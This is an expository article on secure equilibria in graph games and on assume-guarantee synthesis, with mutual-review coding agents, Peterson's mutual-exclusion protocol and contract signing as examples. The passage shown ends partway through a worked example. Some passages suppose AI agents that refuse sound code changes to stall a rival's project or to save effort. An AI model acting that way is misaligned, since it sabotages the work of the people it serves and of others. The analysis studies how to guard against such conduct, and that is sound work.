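# Secure equilibria as a cooperation notion for multi-agent AI systems without enforceable punishments

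## Graph games, equilibria and the secure-equilibrium guarantee

A secure equilibrium is a kind of agreement between the players of a game in which no player can harm another by switching strategies without also harming itself. Chatterjee, Henzinger and Jurdzinski (2004) introduced the notion for two players in *Games with Secure Equilibria*. They were interested in verification, the branch of computer science that proves programs correct, and particularly in systems where each component has its own specification.

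The idea also applies to AI agents that work alongside each other for different owners. If an agent can hurt the others only by failing at its own task, the others have some protection even when no court, platform or operator will punish it. The strength of this protection depends on the exact definition, which uses terms from the theory of games on graphs.

### Games on graphs

In a graph game, players move a single token around a directed graph, which is a finite set of points (vertices) connected by arrows (edges). Each vertex belongs to one player, who chooses which edge the token follows from there. Every vertex has at least one outgoing edge, so the token can always move, and the infinite path it traces is called a play. In *Games on Graphs*, Fijalkow, Aiswarya and colleagues (2023) trace these models to the study of automata and logic. The models later became important for verification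 and for synthesis, the automatic construction of a program or strategy from a formal specification.

Brice (2026), in *Equilibria in Multiplayer Graph Games*, illustrates graph games with an automated dam. The dam owns the vertices where it decides whether to release water or supply power. An opponent owns the vertices where rain may fall or the grid operator may ask for electricity. If the dam keeps the water high, the opponent can send rain and move the token to "flood", so a dam that must never flood has to release water whenever the level is high. Although no dam runs forever, Brice defends infinite play on the grounds that it's hard to bound the number of power requests a dam will get in its lifetime, so a duty to meet every request has no natural last round.

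A smaller game can model two AI coding agents that maintain a shared code base, where neither can merge a change without the other's approval. At its turn, agent 1 approves or refuses a change that agent 2 has proposed. Agent 2 then does the same with a change from agent 1, and they alternate forever. Four vertices are enough. Agent 1 owns one vertex for "agent 2 has just approved" and one for "agent 2 has just refused", and agent 2 owns the matching pair. Each vertex has one outgoing edge for approval and one for refusal.

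What each player is after is its objective, the set of plays that count as a win for it, written φ₁ for player 1 and φ₂ for player 2. A win pays 1 and a loss pays 0. Four kinds of objective matter here:

- **Safety**: the token never enters a bad vertex. The dam never floods.
- **Reachability**: the token visits a target at least once. A particular security patch gets merged some day.
- **Büchi**: the token visits a target infinitely often. An agent's changes keep winning approval, with no last time.
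- **Parity**: every vertex carries a number, and the player wins if the largest number that the token meets infinitely often is even. Put 3 on vertices where the build fails, 2 where a change has just gone through and 1 everywhere else. The player then wins if the build fails only finitely often while changes keep going through.

The parity convention here follows Bruyère's *Computer aided synthesis* (2017). The longer 2005 version of Chatterjee and colleagues' paper uses the smallest number instead of the largest, which makes no substantive difference. Parity objectives can express every ω-regular objective, meaning every condition that a finite automaton can check on an infinite sequence. For example, a Büchi objective is a parity objective with 2 on the targets and 1 elsewhere.

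In the mutual-review example, both objectives are Büchi. Each agent wins if the other approves infinitely often, so neither directly controls its own success.

A strategy specifies a player's move after every possible history of the game. A memoryless strategy, such as "always approve", depends only on the vertex where the token now stands. Other strategies require memory. For example, an agent that approves at its first turn and then copies the other agent's last move needs one bit, to store whether it has moved before. One bit is enough because the current vertex already records the other agent's last move.

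Cooperation often needs memory, even in small games. Chatterjee and colleagues describe a Büchi game in which player 2 can either carry on or move the token to a dead end where both players lose. If player 2 always carries on, player 1 can avoid player 2's target forever and still win. Always choosing the dead end makes player 2 lose too. Player 2 can solve this by carrying on if the token has passed through its target since player 2 last chose, and choosing the dead end otherwise.

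### From Nash equilibrium to secure equilibrium

A strategy profile contains one strategy for each player, so it determines a single play. A deviation is one player's switch to a different strategy while the others keep theirs. The profile is a Nash equilibrium if no deviation raises the deviator's payoff. Bruyère compares a Nash equilibrium to a contract that nobody wants to break as long as the others follow it.

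Suppose both coding agents always approve each other's changes. Both win and neither can do better, so the profile is a Nash equilibrium. But it is a poor contract, because agent 2 could start refusing every change that agent 1 proposes. Agent 1 would keep approving, so agent 2 would still win, but agent 1 would lose. Nash equilibrium doesn't rule out this deviation, because agent 2's payoff stays the same.

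Nor does agent 2 need to bear a grudge for this to happen. Reviewing code takes effort, and an agent with nothing at stake in the other's changes might refuse them simply because refusal is cheaper. *Games with Secure Equilibria* deals with the problem by assuming the worst about ties. Each player first maximises its own payoff, and among outcomes that are equally good for itself it prefers the one that is worse for the other. The order is lexicographic, like the order of words in a dictionary, where the second letter counts only if the first letters agree. In symbols, player 1 prefers the payoffs (v₁′, v₂′) to (v₁, v₂) if

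v₁′ > v₁, or v₁′ = v₁ and v₂′ < v₂.

Player 2 has the same preference with the roles reversed. When players can only win or lose, player 1 ranks the four possible outcomes (1, 0), (1, 1), (0, 0), (0, 1), from best to worst. It prefers mutual success to mutual failure, so it harms player 2 only when doing so does not lower its own payoff. A secure equilibrium is a profile from which no player can deviate to an outcome it prefers under its ranking. *Secure Equilibria in Weighted Games* (2014) shows that the same order works with numerical payoffs. In a small example from Bruyère, a Nash equilibrium gives player 1 a payoff of 1 and player 2 a payoff of 2. This equilibrium is not secure, because player 1 can deviate in a way that keeps its own payoff at 1 and reduces player 2's to 1.

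Secure equilibrium can also be defined as a contract, without reference to spite. A profile is a secure equilibrium if it is a Nash equilibrium and any deviation that lowers the other player's payoff also lowers the deviator's. Chatterjee and colleagues take the name "secure" from this form.

To see why the two forms agree, suppose player 2 deviates and the payoffs change from (v₁, v₂) to (v₁′, v₂′).

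The lexicographic form implies the contract form. Player 2 has no deviation it prefers, so v₂′ can never exceed v₂, and the profile is a Nash equilibrium. If a deviation does not lower player 2's payoff, then v₂′ = v₂, and v₁′ cannot be below v₁, as the contract form requires, because otherwise player 2 would prefer to deviate.

Now suppose the contract form holds. A deviation that player 2 prefers would have to either raise v₂, which the Nash condition rules out, or leave v₂ unchanged and lower v₁, which the added condition rules out. The same argument works for player 1 with the roles swapped. It depends on there being only one other player. With three or more players, a deviation can hurt one of the others and help another, and there are several competing definitions of secure equilibrium.

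### Why copying works

In the coding-agent example, if each agent approves at its first turn and afterwards copies the other's last move, both approve forever, so both win.

Each of these strategies is retaliating in Chatterjee and colleagues' sense, which means that if the player using it loses, the other player loses too, whatever the other player does. For agent 1, this requires that φ₂ implies φ₁ on every play its strategy allows. Suppose agent 1 loses. Then agent 2 approves only finitely often. After its first turn, agent 1 approves only when it copies an approval from agent 2, so agent 1 also approves only finitely often, and agent 2 loses. The same argument holds for agent 2 with the agents swapped.

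Both agents meet their objectives and so already receive the highest possible payoff, which makes the profile a Nash equilibrium. It is also a secure equilibrium, because if either agent deviates and still wins, the other agent's retaliating strategy ensures that the other agent wins too. Nayak and Schmuck (2024), in *Most General Winning Secure Equilibria Synthesis in Graph Games*, call a secure equilibrium in which both agents meet their objectives a winning secure equilibrium.

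Other profiles of the same game make a useful comparison.

| Agent 1 | Agent 2 | Payoffs | Nash equilibrium | Secure equilibrium |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| copies | copies | (1, 1) | yes | yes |
| always approves | always approves | (1, 1) | yes | no, either can refuse everything and still win |
| copies | always approves | (1, 1) | yes | no, agent 1 can refuse everything and still win |
| always approves | always refuses | (0, 1) | yes | no, agent 1 loses anyway and can make agent 2 lose |
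| always refuses | always refuses | (0, 0) | yes | yes |

All five are Nash equilibria, so the Nash condition rules out little in this game. The row where only agent 1 copies shows that retaliation protects only the agent that retaliates, since agent 1's copying keeps agent 1 safe but does nothing for agent 2.

The last row shows that a secure equilibrium need not involve cooperation. Two agents that refuse everything are in a secure equilibrium, because neither can push a payoff below 0. Brice makes the same observation about two people who earn money only if both sign a document, where never signing is also a secure equilibrium. Someone who wants cooperation therefore has to require a *winning* secure equilibrium. The game in the table has one, and both agents prefer it to refusing everything.

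### What the guarantee covers

A winning secure equilibrium guarantees that if agent 1 keeps to its strategy, then whatever agent 2 does, either agent 1 meets its objective or agent 2 fails to meet its own. Agent 2 has the same guarantee.

This is weaker than a guarantee that agent 1 will succeed. No strategy could guarantee that, because agent 1's changes need agent 2's approval and agent 2 can always refuse. Chatterjee and colleagues present this weakening as the purpose of their approach. Traditional correctness proofs assume the absolute worst about a component's surroundings, that the rest of the system will do whatever makes the component fail. Their alternative assumes only the relative worst, that the other component will do any damage compatible with meeting its own specification. This assumption is reasonable for components built by the same engineering team, but for AI agents from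 rival companies it carries a real risk of being wrong about what the other side cares about.

The guarantee does not cover an agent that will accept a loss to harm others. Suppose agent 2's owner would welcome a stalled project because it would help a competing product. Agent 2 can then refuse everything. If agent 1 copies the refusals, both agents lose by their stated objectives, but the project stalls as agent 2's owner hoped. This outcome is consistent with the definition. In *Existence of Secure Equilibrium in Multi-Player Games with Perfect Information*, De Pril, Flesch and colleagues (2014) set aside deviations that leave the deviator worse off, remarking that they are not in that player's interest. Among the remaining deviations, secure equilibria exclude the sort that *Pessimism of the Will, Optimism of the Intellect* (2024), a paper on protocols for fair exchange, calls "nuisance-only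 deviations".

The guarantee also covers only harm to the stated objective. If agent 2 approved only one change in a hundred and agent 1 copied it, both would still get infinitely many approvals, so both would win. Under the definition, neither would be harmed, even though the project would be crippled. A numerical payoff fixes this particular problem. If each agent's payoff is the long-run share of its changes that are approved, the copying profile is still a secure equilibrium, because the two shares are always equal when one agent copies the other. If agent 2 lowers agent 1's share, its own share falls by the same amount.

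The definitions of deviation and strategy add two more conditions. Only one player deviates at a time, while the other keeps to the agreement. Every player also sees every move, because a strategy takes the true history of the game as its input. Without this second condition, Agent 1 could mistake a refusal for an approval and fail to copy it.

Copying also makes a single mistake permanent. If agent 2 refuses one change by mistake and then goes back to copying, agent 1 copies the refusal, agent 2 copies agent 1's refusal, and no change is ever approved again. The dead-end game has the same feature. Nayak and Schmuck discuss a version in which a single departure from the agreed moves sends the token into a loop where neither player can win. A secure equilibrium permits this because the player who departed also loses.

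After such a slip, agent 1 would do better to forgive. One approval would be enough, since agent 2 would copy it and both would win. The agreement therefore depends on a threat that agent 1 would have no interest in carrying out, which game theorists call a non-credible threat. Brice discusses the standard remedy, subgame-perfect equilibrium, which requires the strategies to form a Nash equilibrium after every possible history and not just at the start. The copying profile fails that test. This matters little for a fixed program, which runs its code whether or not the code still serves its owner, but it probably matters more for an AI agent that reconsiders its plan at every step and whose counterpart knows that it does.

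### Retaliation and external punishment

Agent 1 retaliates when it refuses a change because agent 2 refused one. The rules of the game already allow this move, which prevents agent 2 from achieving its objective if agent 2 persists. Agent 1 needs no authority over agent 2 to retaliate. Retaliation works because agent 2 depends on agent 1's approvals, and it would stop working if agent 2 could send its changes to another reviewer.

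External punishment comes from outside the game, such as a fine, a lawsuit or an operator shutting the agent down. Somebody must be able to find out what happened, decide that it was a breach and impose the penalty, but the victim doesn't have to do anything. If the platform's operator shut down any agent that refused sound changes, both coding agents could go back to approving unconditionally, because refusing would now carry a penalty. In effect, the operator has changed the payoffs, and the simple Nash equilibrium of the altered game might provide enough security.

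The literature's vocabulary blurs this distinction. Chatterjee and colleagues describe secure equilibria as "enforceable contracts", which suggests legal enforcement, but they mean enforcement only through the other player's moves. Nayak and Schmuck write that the retaliating strategy "punishes" a deviation. Bruyère uses the same word for a method that long predates secure equilibria, in which the players agree on a path and, if one of them leaves it, the others together hold that player to the worst payoff they can impose. In all these cases the punishment is retaliation, so a secure equilibrium can do without courts and operators while still relying heavily on retaliation.

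Whether an enforcer counts as external depends partly on what the modeller includes in the game. Protocols for fair exchange often involve a trusted third party, such as an escrow service, that steps in when one side cheats. If the model leaves the escrow service out of the game, the service is an external enforcer. *Pessimism of the Will, Optimism of the Intellect* instead lets such third parties enter as regular players. The escrow service's interventions then become moves in the game, and the analysis has to consider that it might side with one of the parties against the other.

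## The case for secure equilibria: cooperation that needs no outside enforcer

Many games have several Nash equilibria, and the Nash condition does not determine which one to expect. The mutual-review game has Nash equilibria in which both agents win, both lose, or either one wins alone. Game theorists often narrow the choice with a cooperative criterion, such as the sum of the payoffs, but Chatterjee and colleagues chose an adversarial one. They keep only the equilibria that remain stable when each player will hurt the other whenever it can do so without lowering its own payoff.

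Secure equilibria are appealing because any cooperation that survives in them doesn't depend on goodwill. Chatterjee and colleagues write that the players in the dead-end game cooperate "for purely selfish motives (and not some social reason)". Each player can take away what the other wants, so nobody outside the game has to notice or penalise a breach.

The assumption also suits the way engineers build systems. The parts of a system usually have different specifications, so engineers can't assume that one part will help another. But the specifications are rarely opposites, so no part will violate its own specification just to make another fail. AI agents with different owners are often in a similar position. One company's coding agent has no reason to give up its own task to help another company's agent, or to fail at its own task just to cause trouble.

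### Why every vertex has one best secure payoff

How much the players need each other depends on where the token starts. A strategy is strongly winning for player 1 if, whatever player 2 does, it guarantees φ₁ ∧ ¬φ₂, meaning that player 1 wins and player 2 loses. Chatterjee and colleagues prove, as their main theorem, that every vertex of a two-player graph game belongs to exactly one of four sets.

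| Set | What the players can do from there | Best secure payoff |
|---|---|---|
| W₁₀ | player 1 has a strongly winning strategy | (1, 0) |
| W₀₁ | player 2 has a strongly winning strategy | (0, 1) |
| W₁₁ | both can retaliate, and some pair of retaliating strategies makes both win | (1, 1) |
| W₀₀ | both can retaliate, but every pair of retaliating strategies makes both lose | (0, 0) |

The theorem holds for all Borel objectives, a very large class that includes every ω-regular objective.

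The proof relies on a result about zero-sum games, in which one player wins exactly when the other loses. Donald Martin proved in 1975 that turn-based zero-sum games with a Borel objective ψ are determined, meaning that if player 1 cannot guarantee ψ, then player 2 can guarantee that ψ fails. Games with simultaneous moves may not be determined. In rock-paper-scissors, for example, neither player can guarantee that they will win or that the other won't.

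Let ψ be φ₁ ∧ ¬φ₂, and suppose player 1 has no strongly winning strategy from a given vertex. By determinacy, player 2 has a strategy from that vertex which guarantees that ψ fails, so player 1 wins only if player 2 also wins. This is the definition of a retaliating strategy. Player 2 can therefore retaliate from every vertex outside W₁₀, and by the same argument player 1 can retaliate from every vertex outside W₀₁.

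Each player has a retaliating strategy from any vertex outside both of those sets. If both players use one, they either both win or both lose. The vertex is in W₁₁ if some pair of retaliating strategies makes both win, and in W₀₀ otherwise.

This is probably the best theoretical argument for secure equilibria. Designers don't need to assume separately that players can retaliate, because in a two-player game each player can, unless the other can beat it outright.

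The same reasoning shows why the best secure payoff is unique. From W₁₀, player 1 can always switch to its strongly winning strategy and get its favourite outcome, so (1, 0) is the only secure payoff. From W₁₁ or W₀₀, a one-sided win can't be secure, because it is the loser's least favourite outcome and the loser could do better by retaliating. That leaves (1, 1) and (0, 0), and both players prefer (1, 1) where it is available.

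Two designers whose agents start in W₁₁ therefore have no conflict over which secure payoff to aim for. They may still have to agree on a pair of strategies, since several pairs can produce the same payoff.

Uniqueness depends on payoffs being wins or losses. Chatterjee and colleagues describe a one-shot game in which two players earn (2, 1) if both choose the first option, (1, 2) if both choose the second, and nothing if their choices differ. Both ways of matching are secure equilibria, and the players prefer different ones. There are still two secure payoffs if player 1 moves first and player 2 sees the move. The secure payoff is (2, 1) if player 2's strategy is to choose the first option whatever player 1 does, and (1, 2) if it is to choose the second whatever player 1 does.

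Players could also break ties kindly, each helping the other whenever doing so doesn't lower their own payoff. Chatterjee and colleagues reject this rule because it can leave several best outcomes even when each player can only win or lose. In their example, player 1 can send the token to player 2's target or pass it to player 2, who can send it to player 1's target or pass it back. Reaching either target ends the contest, so only one player can win, and only by the other's choice. Under kind tie-breaking, either player might let the other win. Under the adversarial rule, there is a single best outcome, in which they pass the token back and forth forever and both lose.

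### Computing a secure equilibrium

The four sets lead directly to an algorithm:

1. Solve the zero-sum game in which player 1 tries to achieve φ₁ ∧ ¬φ₂. The vertices from which it succeeds are W₁₀.
2. Solve the matching game for player 2, which gives W₀₁.
3. Delete both sets from the graph. In what remains, look for infinite paths that satisfy φ₁ and φ₂ together. The vertices where such paths begin are W₁₁.
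4. Everything left over is W₀₀.

The joint path has to avoid the deleted vertices because a player who could win alone from one of them would abandon the agreement on arrival. Step 3 is an ordinary graph search because the players are cooperating.

To turn the path into an equilibrium, Chatterjee and colleagues add threats. Each player follows the path as long as the other does. If player 2 leaves it at a point where player 2 cannot guarantee φ₂ alone, then by determinacy player 1 can force φ₂ to fail, and switches to a strategy that does. No threat against player 2 is needed if the path reaches a vertex where player 1 can guarantee φ₁ alone, but not while also making φ₂ fail. Player 1 then plays to guarantee φ₁, and player 2 plays a retaliating strategy, which ensures that φ₂ holds if φ₁ does, so both hold. The same argument works with the players swapped.

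In the mutual-review game, steps 1 and 2 delete nothing, because neither agent can force the other to approve its changes. The path on which both always approve satisfies both objectives, so all four vertices are in W₁₁. The threat is permanent refusal, so each agent's strategy is to approve until the other refuses once, then refuse forever. This is harsher than copying, because a copying agent resumes approval when the other does.

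If agent 1 gets a second reviewer that approves everything, agent 1 can refuse all of agent 2's changes and still win. Every vertex then moves to W₁₀, and no secure agreement protects agent 2. A designer can learn this by running the algorithm before deploying either agent.

The cost depends mainly on how the designer writes the objectives. A common language is linear temporal logic (LTL), which has operators such as "always" and "eventually". For LTL objectives, Chatterjee and colleagues show that finding the four sets is 2EXPTIME-complete, which means that the worst-case time grows doubly exponentially with the combined length ℓ of the two formulas. For a graph of size n, their time bound is of order

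n^(2^ℓ) × 2^(2^(ℓ log ℓ)).

That complexity is daunting for long specifications, but ordinary LTL synthesis against a hostile environment is also 2EXPTIME-complete, so requiring security does not put the problem in a higher complexity class.

For parity objectives, the problem is in co-NP, the class of problems in which every "no" answer has a short proof. It can be solved in time of order (nd)^(2d), where n is the size of the graph and d is the number of priorities. This bound grows much faster with d than with n. With n = 1,000, raising d from 2 to 4 raises the bound from about 10¹³ to more than 10²⁸. These are worst-case figures, and combinations of Büchi objectives take only polynomial time. *Secure Equilibria in Weighted Games* extends the algorithms to numerical payoffs.

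Secure equilibria also help with verification. Chatterjee and colleagues replace the traditional worst-case proof for each component with an easier one. One proof shows that the starting vertex is in W₁₀ or W₁₁, and the other shows that it is in W₀₁ or W₁₁. Since the vertex can be in only one of these sets, it must be in W₁₁. These proofs succeed for both agents in the mutual-review game, where the traditional ones fail.

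### Mutual exclusion and Peterson's protocol

In *Assume-Guarantee Synthesis*, Chatterjee and Henzinger (2007) applied the idea to a classic problem in concurrent programming. Two processes share a resource that only one may use at a time, and the code that uses it is the process's critical section. Process 1's specification, Φ₁, requires that the processes are never in their critical sections at the same time, and that whenever process 1 requests entry, it eventually gets in. Φ₂ is the same with the roles swapped. A scheduler decides which process runs next, and it may choose any order in which both keep getting turns.

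The program is complete except for one waiting condition in each process, and the synthesis problem is to choose these conditions. Process 1 requests entry by raising flag[1]. It then sets a shared variable, turn, to 2, waits while its condition holds, and enters. On leaving, it lowers its flag, and it may wait any length of time before requesting entry again, or never do so. Process 2 does the same with the numbers swapped. Chatterjee and Henzinger count 256 possible conditions and discard all but eight as useless.

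A purely cooperative formulation requires only that the two finished processes meet both specifications when run together. This allows a poor protocol in which process 1 waits while turn is 2, process 2 waits while turn is 1, and both always make another request. Only process 2 sets turn to 1, so process 1 can keep entering its critical section only if process 2 keeps making requests. If process 2 makes one request and then stops, process 1 eventually waits forever.

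A purely competitive formulation requires each process to meet its specification whatever the other does, which no protocol can guarantee. Once process 1 is in its critical section, process 2 could enter too and violate process 1's specification, Φ₁. If process 1 stays out to avoid this, it violates Φ₁ itself by never entering.

Chatterjee and Henzinger propose a formulation between these two, which they call assume-guarantee synthesis. For every fair scheduler, it requires:

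- Φ₂ → Φ₁ when the finished process 1 runs with any version of process 2;
- Φ₁ → Φ₂ when the finished process 2 runs with any version of process 1;
- Φ₁ ∧ Φ₂ when the two finished processes run together.

They prove that a solution exists exactly when the corresponding game has a winning secure equilibrium, with the scheduler as a third player whose objective is fairness. Barging in no longer rules out every protocol, because it breaks process 2's specification too. Process 2 can still look for ways to lock process 1 out while meeting its own specification, and this eliminates seven of the eight conditions.

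| Process 1 waits while | How process 2 can lock it out and still win |
|---|---|
| flag[1] is up; flag[2] is up; turn = 1; flag[1] is up and turn = 1; flag[2] is up and turn = 1 | It keeps asking. Whenever process 1 gets to check, both flags are up and turn is 1. |
| turn = 2; flag[1] is up and turn = 2 | It enters once and never asks again, so turn stays at 2. |
| flag[2] is up and turn = 2 | It can't. To block process 1 it must raise its flag and then stay outside forever, which breaks Φ₂. |

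The remaining condition and its mirror image for process 2 make up the protocol that Gary Peterson published in 1981, which textbooks still teach. Chatterjee and Henzinger believed this was the first use of any kind of Nash equilibrium in system design.

The result is elegant, but the algorithm started from a program that already contained the two flags, the turn variable and the order in which each process sets them, which make up much of Peterson's idea. The example is better evidence about the formulation than about the algorithm. A fragile protocol met the cooperative requirement, no protocol met the competitive one, and the secure requirement led to the protocol that programmers actually use.

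The secure formulation also depends on mutual exclusion appearing in both specifications. If only Φ₁ included it, process 2 could enter the critical section while process 1 was there without violating its own specification, and the secure formulation would fail just as the competitive one does. Retaliation would not help process 1, because Φ₁ would already be violated.

### Signing contracts online

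The second application is digital contract signing, in which two parties exchange signatures over a network. Whoever signs first may not receive the other's signature in return. Chatterjee and Raman (2010), in *Assume-Guarantee Synthesis for Digital Contract Signing*, studied protocols that address this problem with a trusted third party, who steps in only if a signer asks for help.

A normal run has four messages. The originator sends an offer, the recipient sends back its intent to sign, the originator sends its signature, and the recipient sends its own. If something goes wrong, a signer can ask the third party to abort the exchange or to resolve it. Aborting produces an abort token, and resolving produces a replacement signature that anyone can verify. Messages between the signers may get lost, but messages to and from the third party always arrive eventually.

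Each of the three participants has an objective written in linear temporal logic (LTL). The originator must send its offer and then get either the recipient's signature, or an abort token and the assurance that the recipient never gets the originator's signature. The recipient has the equivalent objective once it receives an offer. The third party must answer requests and treat the signers alike, so that both get signatures or both get abort tokens. Chatterjee and Raman prove that the exchange is fair if all three objectives hold.

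The competitive formulation fails again, since the recipient has no defence if the originator and the third party may do anything. The cooperative formulation allows a third party that sends a signature only to the signer who asked for it. This works if both signers ask, but a dishonest recipient can ask immediately after receiving the offer, collect the originator's signature and stop responding. The originator can't ask for the recipient's signature, because it never received the recipient's message of intent.

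Assume-guarantee synthesis does better because, as Chatterjee and Raman prove, every solution is attack-free, which means that no group of participants can meet all its objectives while making someone outside the group fail. They then test three published protocols against this standard. All three use the same four messages and differ in how the third party responds.

| Protocol | How the third party responds | Result |
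|---|---|---|
| Asokan-Shoup-Waidner (ASW) | replies only to the signer who asked | fails, either signer can cheat the other |
| Garay-Jakobsson-MacKenzie (GJM) | replies only to the signer who asked, and never reverses itself | fails, but only on the third party's objective |
| Kremer-Markowitch (KM) | replies to both signers at once, then ignores further requests | passes |

In the ASW protocol, the recipient can carry out the attack just described. When the originator then tries to abort, the third party tells it to resolve instead, which the originator can't do. The originator can also cheat by obtaining a replacement signature and then aborting the exchange. Other researchers had already reported these attacks, so they can be used to check the method. Chatterjee and Raman argue that synthesis could have discovered them automatically.

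The GJM failure is much less serious. Suppose the recipient receives the originator's signature and goes silent. The originator asks the third party for a replacement signature and gets one, so both signers have what they want. But the third party has now sent a signature to only one of them, which violates its objective of treating them alike. Chatterjee and Raman acknowledge that a designer could give the third party a weaker objective, so the failure probably reflects their specification more than any danger to the signers.

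Their analysis also led to a new protocol. In the three existing protocols, only the originator can abort. A recipient that changes its mind after sending its message of intent cannot back out, because the originator can have the third party resolve the exchange. In the new protocol, the recipient can also ask to abort. The third party then asks the originator whether it wants to go ahead. If the originator says yes in time, both get signatures. Otherwise, both get abort tokens.

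This symmetry requires stronger assumptions. Messages to and from the third party must arrive within a known time, which Chatterjee and Raman concede may be impractical, and the third party must follow its prescribed behaviour. The researchers designed the extended protocol themselves, using what they learned from their prototype, which generated all the solutions of the original problem.

The signers still depend on two other parties, which complicates the claim that secure equilibria need no outside enforcer. First, the method fails without the third party. Once the signers have exchanged intentions, the originator can withhold its signature, in which case nobody gets a contract, or send it, in which case the recipient has everything it wants and can stop, because the originator has nothing left to withhold. Computer scientists already knew that deterministic signing protocols need a third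 party, and Chatterjee and Raman derive the same result from the game. Their third party is a player inside the game and imposes no fines, but the signers still have to find one and trust it. Second, the signatures are worth having only because a signer can show them to an adjudicator later, and the game assumes that this adjudicator exists.

The second finding is that a protocol can be secure but useless. In the smallest solution, the originator sends its offer and then always aborts. All three objectives hold and nobody can cheat, but nobody signs anything. Chatterjee and Raman therefore have to add a separate requirement that some run ends with both signatures exchanged.

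### Conditions behind the successes

Both applications involve only three players. One has two processes and a scheduler, and the other has two signers and a third party. The scheduler is an especially easy third player to accommodate, because it can be fair whatever the processes do.

The objectives in both cases capture everything the designers cared about, except the extra requirement that signing be possible. They could do so because the tasks are narrow. An AI agent's instruction to "improve the code base" is much more open to interpretation than "never in the critical section together." The mutual-review game looks as well specified as mutual exclusion only because it assumes each agent's only goal is to get its changes approved.

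The signing game has few moves, and they are easy to recognise. The recipient has four, counting doing nothing, so the prototype could explore every possible sequence of messages. Chatterjee and Raman also assume that whoever receives a message can check its sender and contents. Silence might mean a lost message or a refusal, but under the protocol the remedy for both is to contact the third party. If agents reviewing each other's code can't tell a sound objection from an obstructive one, no single remedy covers both, and synthesis under partial information is generally much harder.

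Even where these conditions hold, the game graph can be too large to analyse, so Chatterjee and Henzinger give rules for working with simplified versions. Each process gets its own simplified game, which can leave out details that matter only to the other process. The rules cover safety and Büchi objectives.

### Work since the first applications

Other researchers took up the idea, mostly as theory. *On (Subgame Perfect) Secure Equilibrium in Quantitative Reachability Games* (2012) describes secure equilibrium as especially well suited to assume-guarantee synthesis. It also proposes a version whose threats remain rational after every history, which would rule out non-credible threats.

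Plain Nash equilibrium is still the usual starting point for synthesis with several objectives. *Multi-Player Discrete-Bidding Games; Determinacy, Equilibria, and Complexity* (2026) calls it the basic solution concept for graph games. *Privacy-preserving Nash Equilibrium Synthesis with Partially Ordered Temporal Objectives* (2025) constructs equilibria in which a player who leaves the agreed path faces a punishment strategy. That strategy only keeps the deviator from reaching an outcome it strictly prefers, so a player could still harm the other without making its own outcome worse.

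The most direct recent work on secure equilibria is *Complexity of the Existence of Constrained Secure Equilibria in Multi-Player Games* (Mizuno, Takata and Seki, 2025). Their motivation is synthesis, though they build no new system. They ask whether a game with any number of players has a secure equilibrium in which a chosen set of players wins and the rest lose. A designer would want to know this when one player is the system being built and the others are parts of its environment.

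Their algorithm resembles the two-player one. For each player, it finds the set of vertices from which all the others can jointly stop that player from reaching an outcome it prefers to the chosen one. It then looks for a path that has the chosen winners and stays within the vertices common to all these sets. Mizuno and colleagues show that the problem is in co-NP for Büchi objectives. For parity objectives, it is in PSPACE, the class of problems solvable with a polynomial amount of memory, and is at least as hard as every problem in NP and in co-NP. The most consequential change for AI agents is that everyone except the deviator may have to join in retaliating, whereas in the two-player case the victim retaliates alone.

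## The case for building cooperation into each agent's specification

When a synthesis tool turns a secure equilibrium into code, the code includes the retaliation. Nayak and Schmuck object to this. Synthesis tools tend to produce small, goal-directed strategies, and the simplest reply to any unexpected move is to make the other player lose. In the dead-end game, a single departure therefore makes both players lose. The departure itself may have been harmless, since each player can keep returning to its own target without help as long as neither enters the dead end.

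Their alternative is for someone who designs all the components to give each one a new specification that already includes the cooperation the others need. The components then don't need a way to enforce cooperation among themselves. In the dead-end game, each player's new specification requires it never to enter the dead end, and to reach its own target infinitely often if the other player also stays out. Any program that meets one of these specifications works with any program that meets the other.

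### Specifications in place of strategies

Nayak and Schmuck call such a set of specifications a most general winning secure equilibrium. Despite the name, it contains no strategies. If φ₁ and φ₂ are the original objectives and χ₁ and χ₂ are the new specifications, three conditions must hold:

- General: the plays that satisfy both χ₁ and χ₂ are exactly the plays that satisfy both φ₁ and φ₂, so the new specifications discard no way of cooperating.
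- Realizable: from the starting vertex, each agent can guarantee its own new specification whatever the other does.
- Secure: if each agent uses any strategy that guarantees its new specification, the two strategies form a winning secure equilibrium.

Realizability lets a developer build and check agent 1 without seeing agent 2's code. With security, two designers no longer have to agree on a particular pair of strategies, because any strategy one chooses works with any strategy the other chooses.

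The new specifications have the form

χ₁ = ψ₁ ∧ (ψ₂ → φ₁) and χ₂ = ψ₂ ∧ (ψ₁ → φ₂).

Agent 1 must keep ψ₁ unconditionally, and must meet its objective φ₁ if agent 2 keeps ψ₂. With more than two agents, each must meet its objective if all the others keep their ψ's. Each ψ is an assumption that the other agents may rely on.

The difficulty is finding assumptions that are neither too strict nor too loose. *Computing Adequately Permissive Assumptions for Synthesis* (Anand, Mallik and colleagues, 2023) sets out three requirements, which Nayak and Schmuck adapt. The assumption must be sufficient, meaning that if agent 1 keeps ψ₁, the others can make φ₁ come true. It must be implementable, meaning that agent 1 can keep it without help. And it must be permissive, meaning that every play satisfying φ₁ also satisfies ψ₁, so the assumption excludes only plays on which agent 1 fails anyway.

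For parity objectives, three kinds of rule about an agent's own edges are enough to express such an assumption. The first forbids an edge, the second allows an edge to be taken only finitely often, and the third requires the agent to keep taking one of a given group of edges if the token keeps returning to certain vertices. The algorithm that finds these rules runs in O(n⁴) time for a graph with n vertices.

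### The algorithm on a small example

Nayak and Schmuck's method tightens the assumptions in rounds:

1. Start with no restrictions, so that ψ₁ and ψ₂ are both simply "true".
2. Form χ₁ and χ₂, and check whether each agent can guarantee its own from the starting vertex. If both can, return them.
3. Otherwise, work out which restrictions each agent must place on its own moves to have a chance of meeting its own objective, given that the other agent keeps its current assumption. Add these to ψ₁ and ψ₂.
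4. If nothing has changed, stop without a solution. Otherwise go back to step 2.

Step 3 computes agent 1's restrictions for the combined goal ψ₂ ∧ φ₁. The implication ψ₂ → φ₁ would be useless there, because agent 2 could make it true just by breaking ψ₂.

Their first worked example has six vertices, and the choices that matter arise at three of them.

| Vertex | Who chooses | Possible next vertices |
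|---|---|---|
| v₀ (start) | agent 2 | v₀, v₁, v₃ |
| v₁ | agent 1 | v₀, v₂, v₅ |
| v₃ | agent 1 | v₀, v₄ |

Agent 1 wins if the token eventually stays at v₅ forever. Agent 2 wins if the token eventually stays in {v₄, v₅} forever. From v₂ or v₄, the token can never reach v₅.

| Round | Agent 1's assumption ψ₁ | Agent 2's assumption ψ₂ | Who can guarantee the new specification |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | none | none | neither |
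| 2 | never go from v₁ to v₂ or from v₃ to v₄; go from v₁ to v₀ only finitely often | stay at v₀ only finitely often | agent 2 only |
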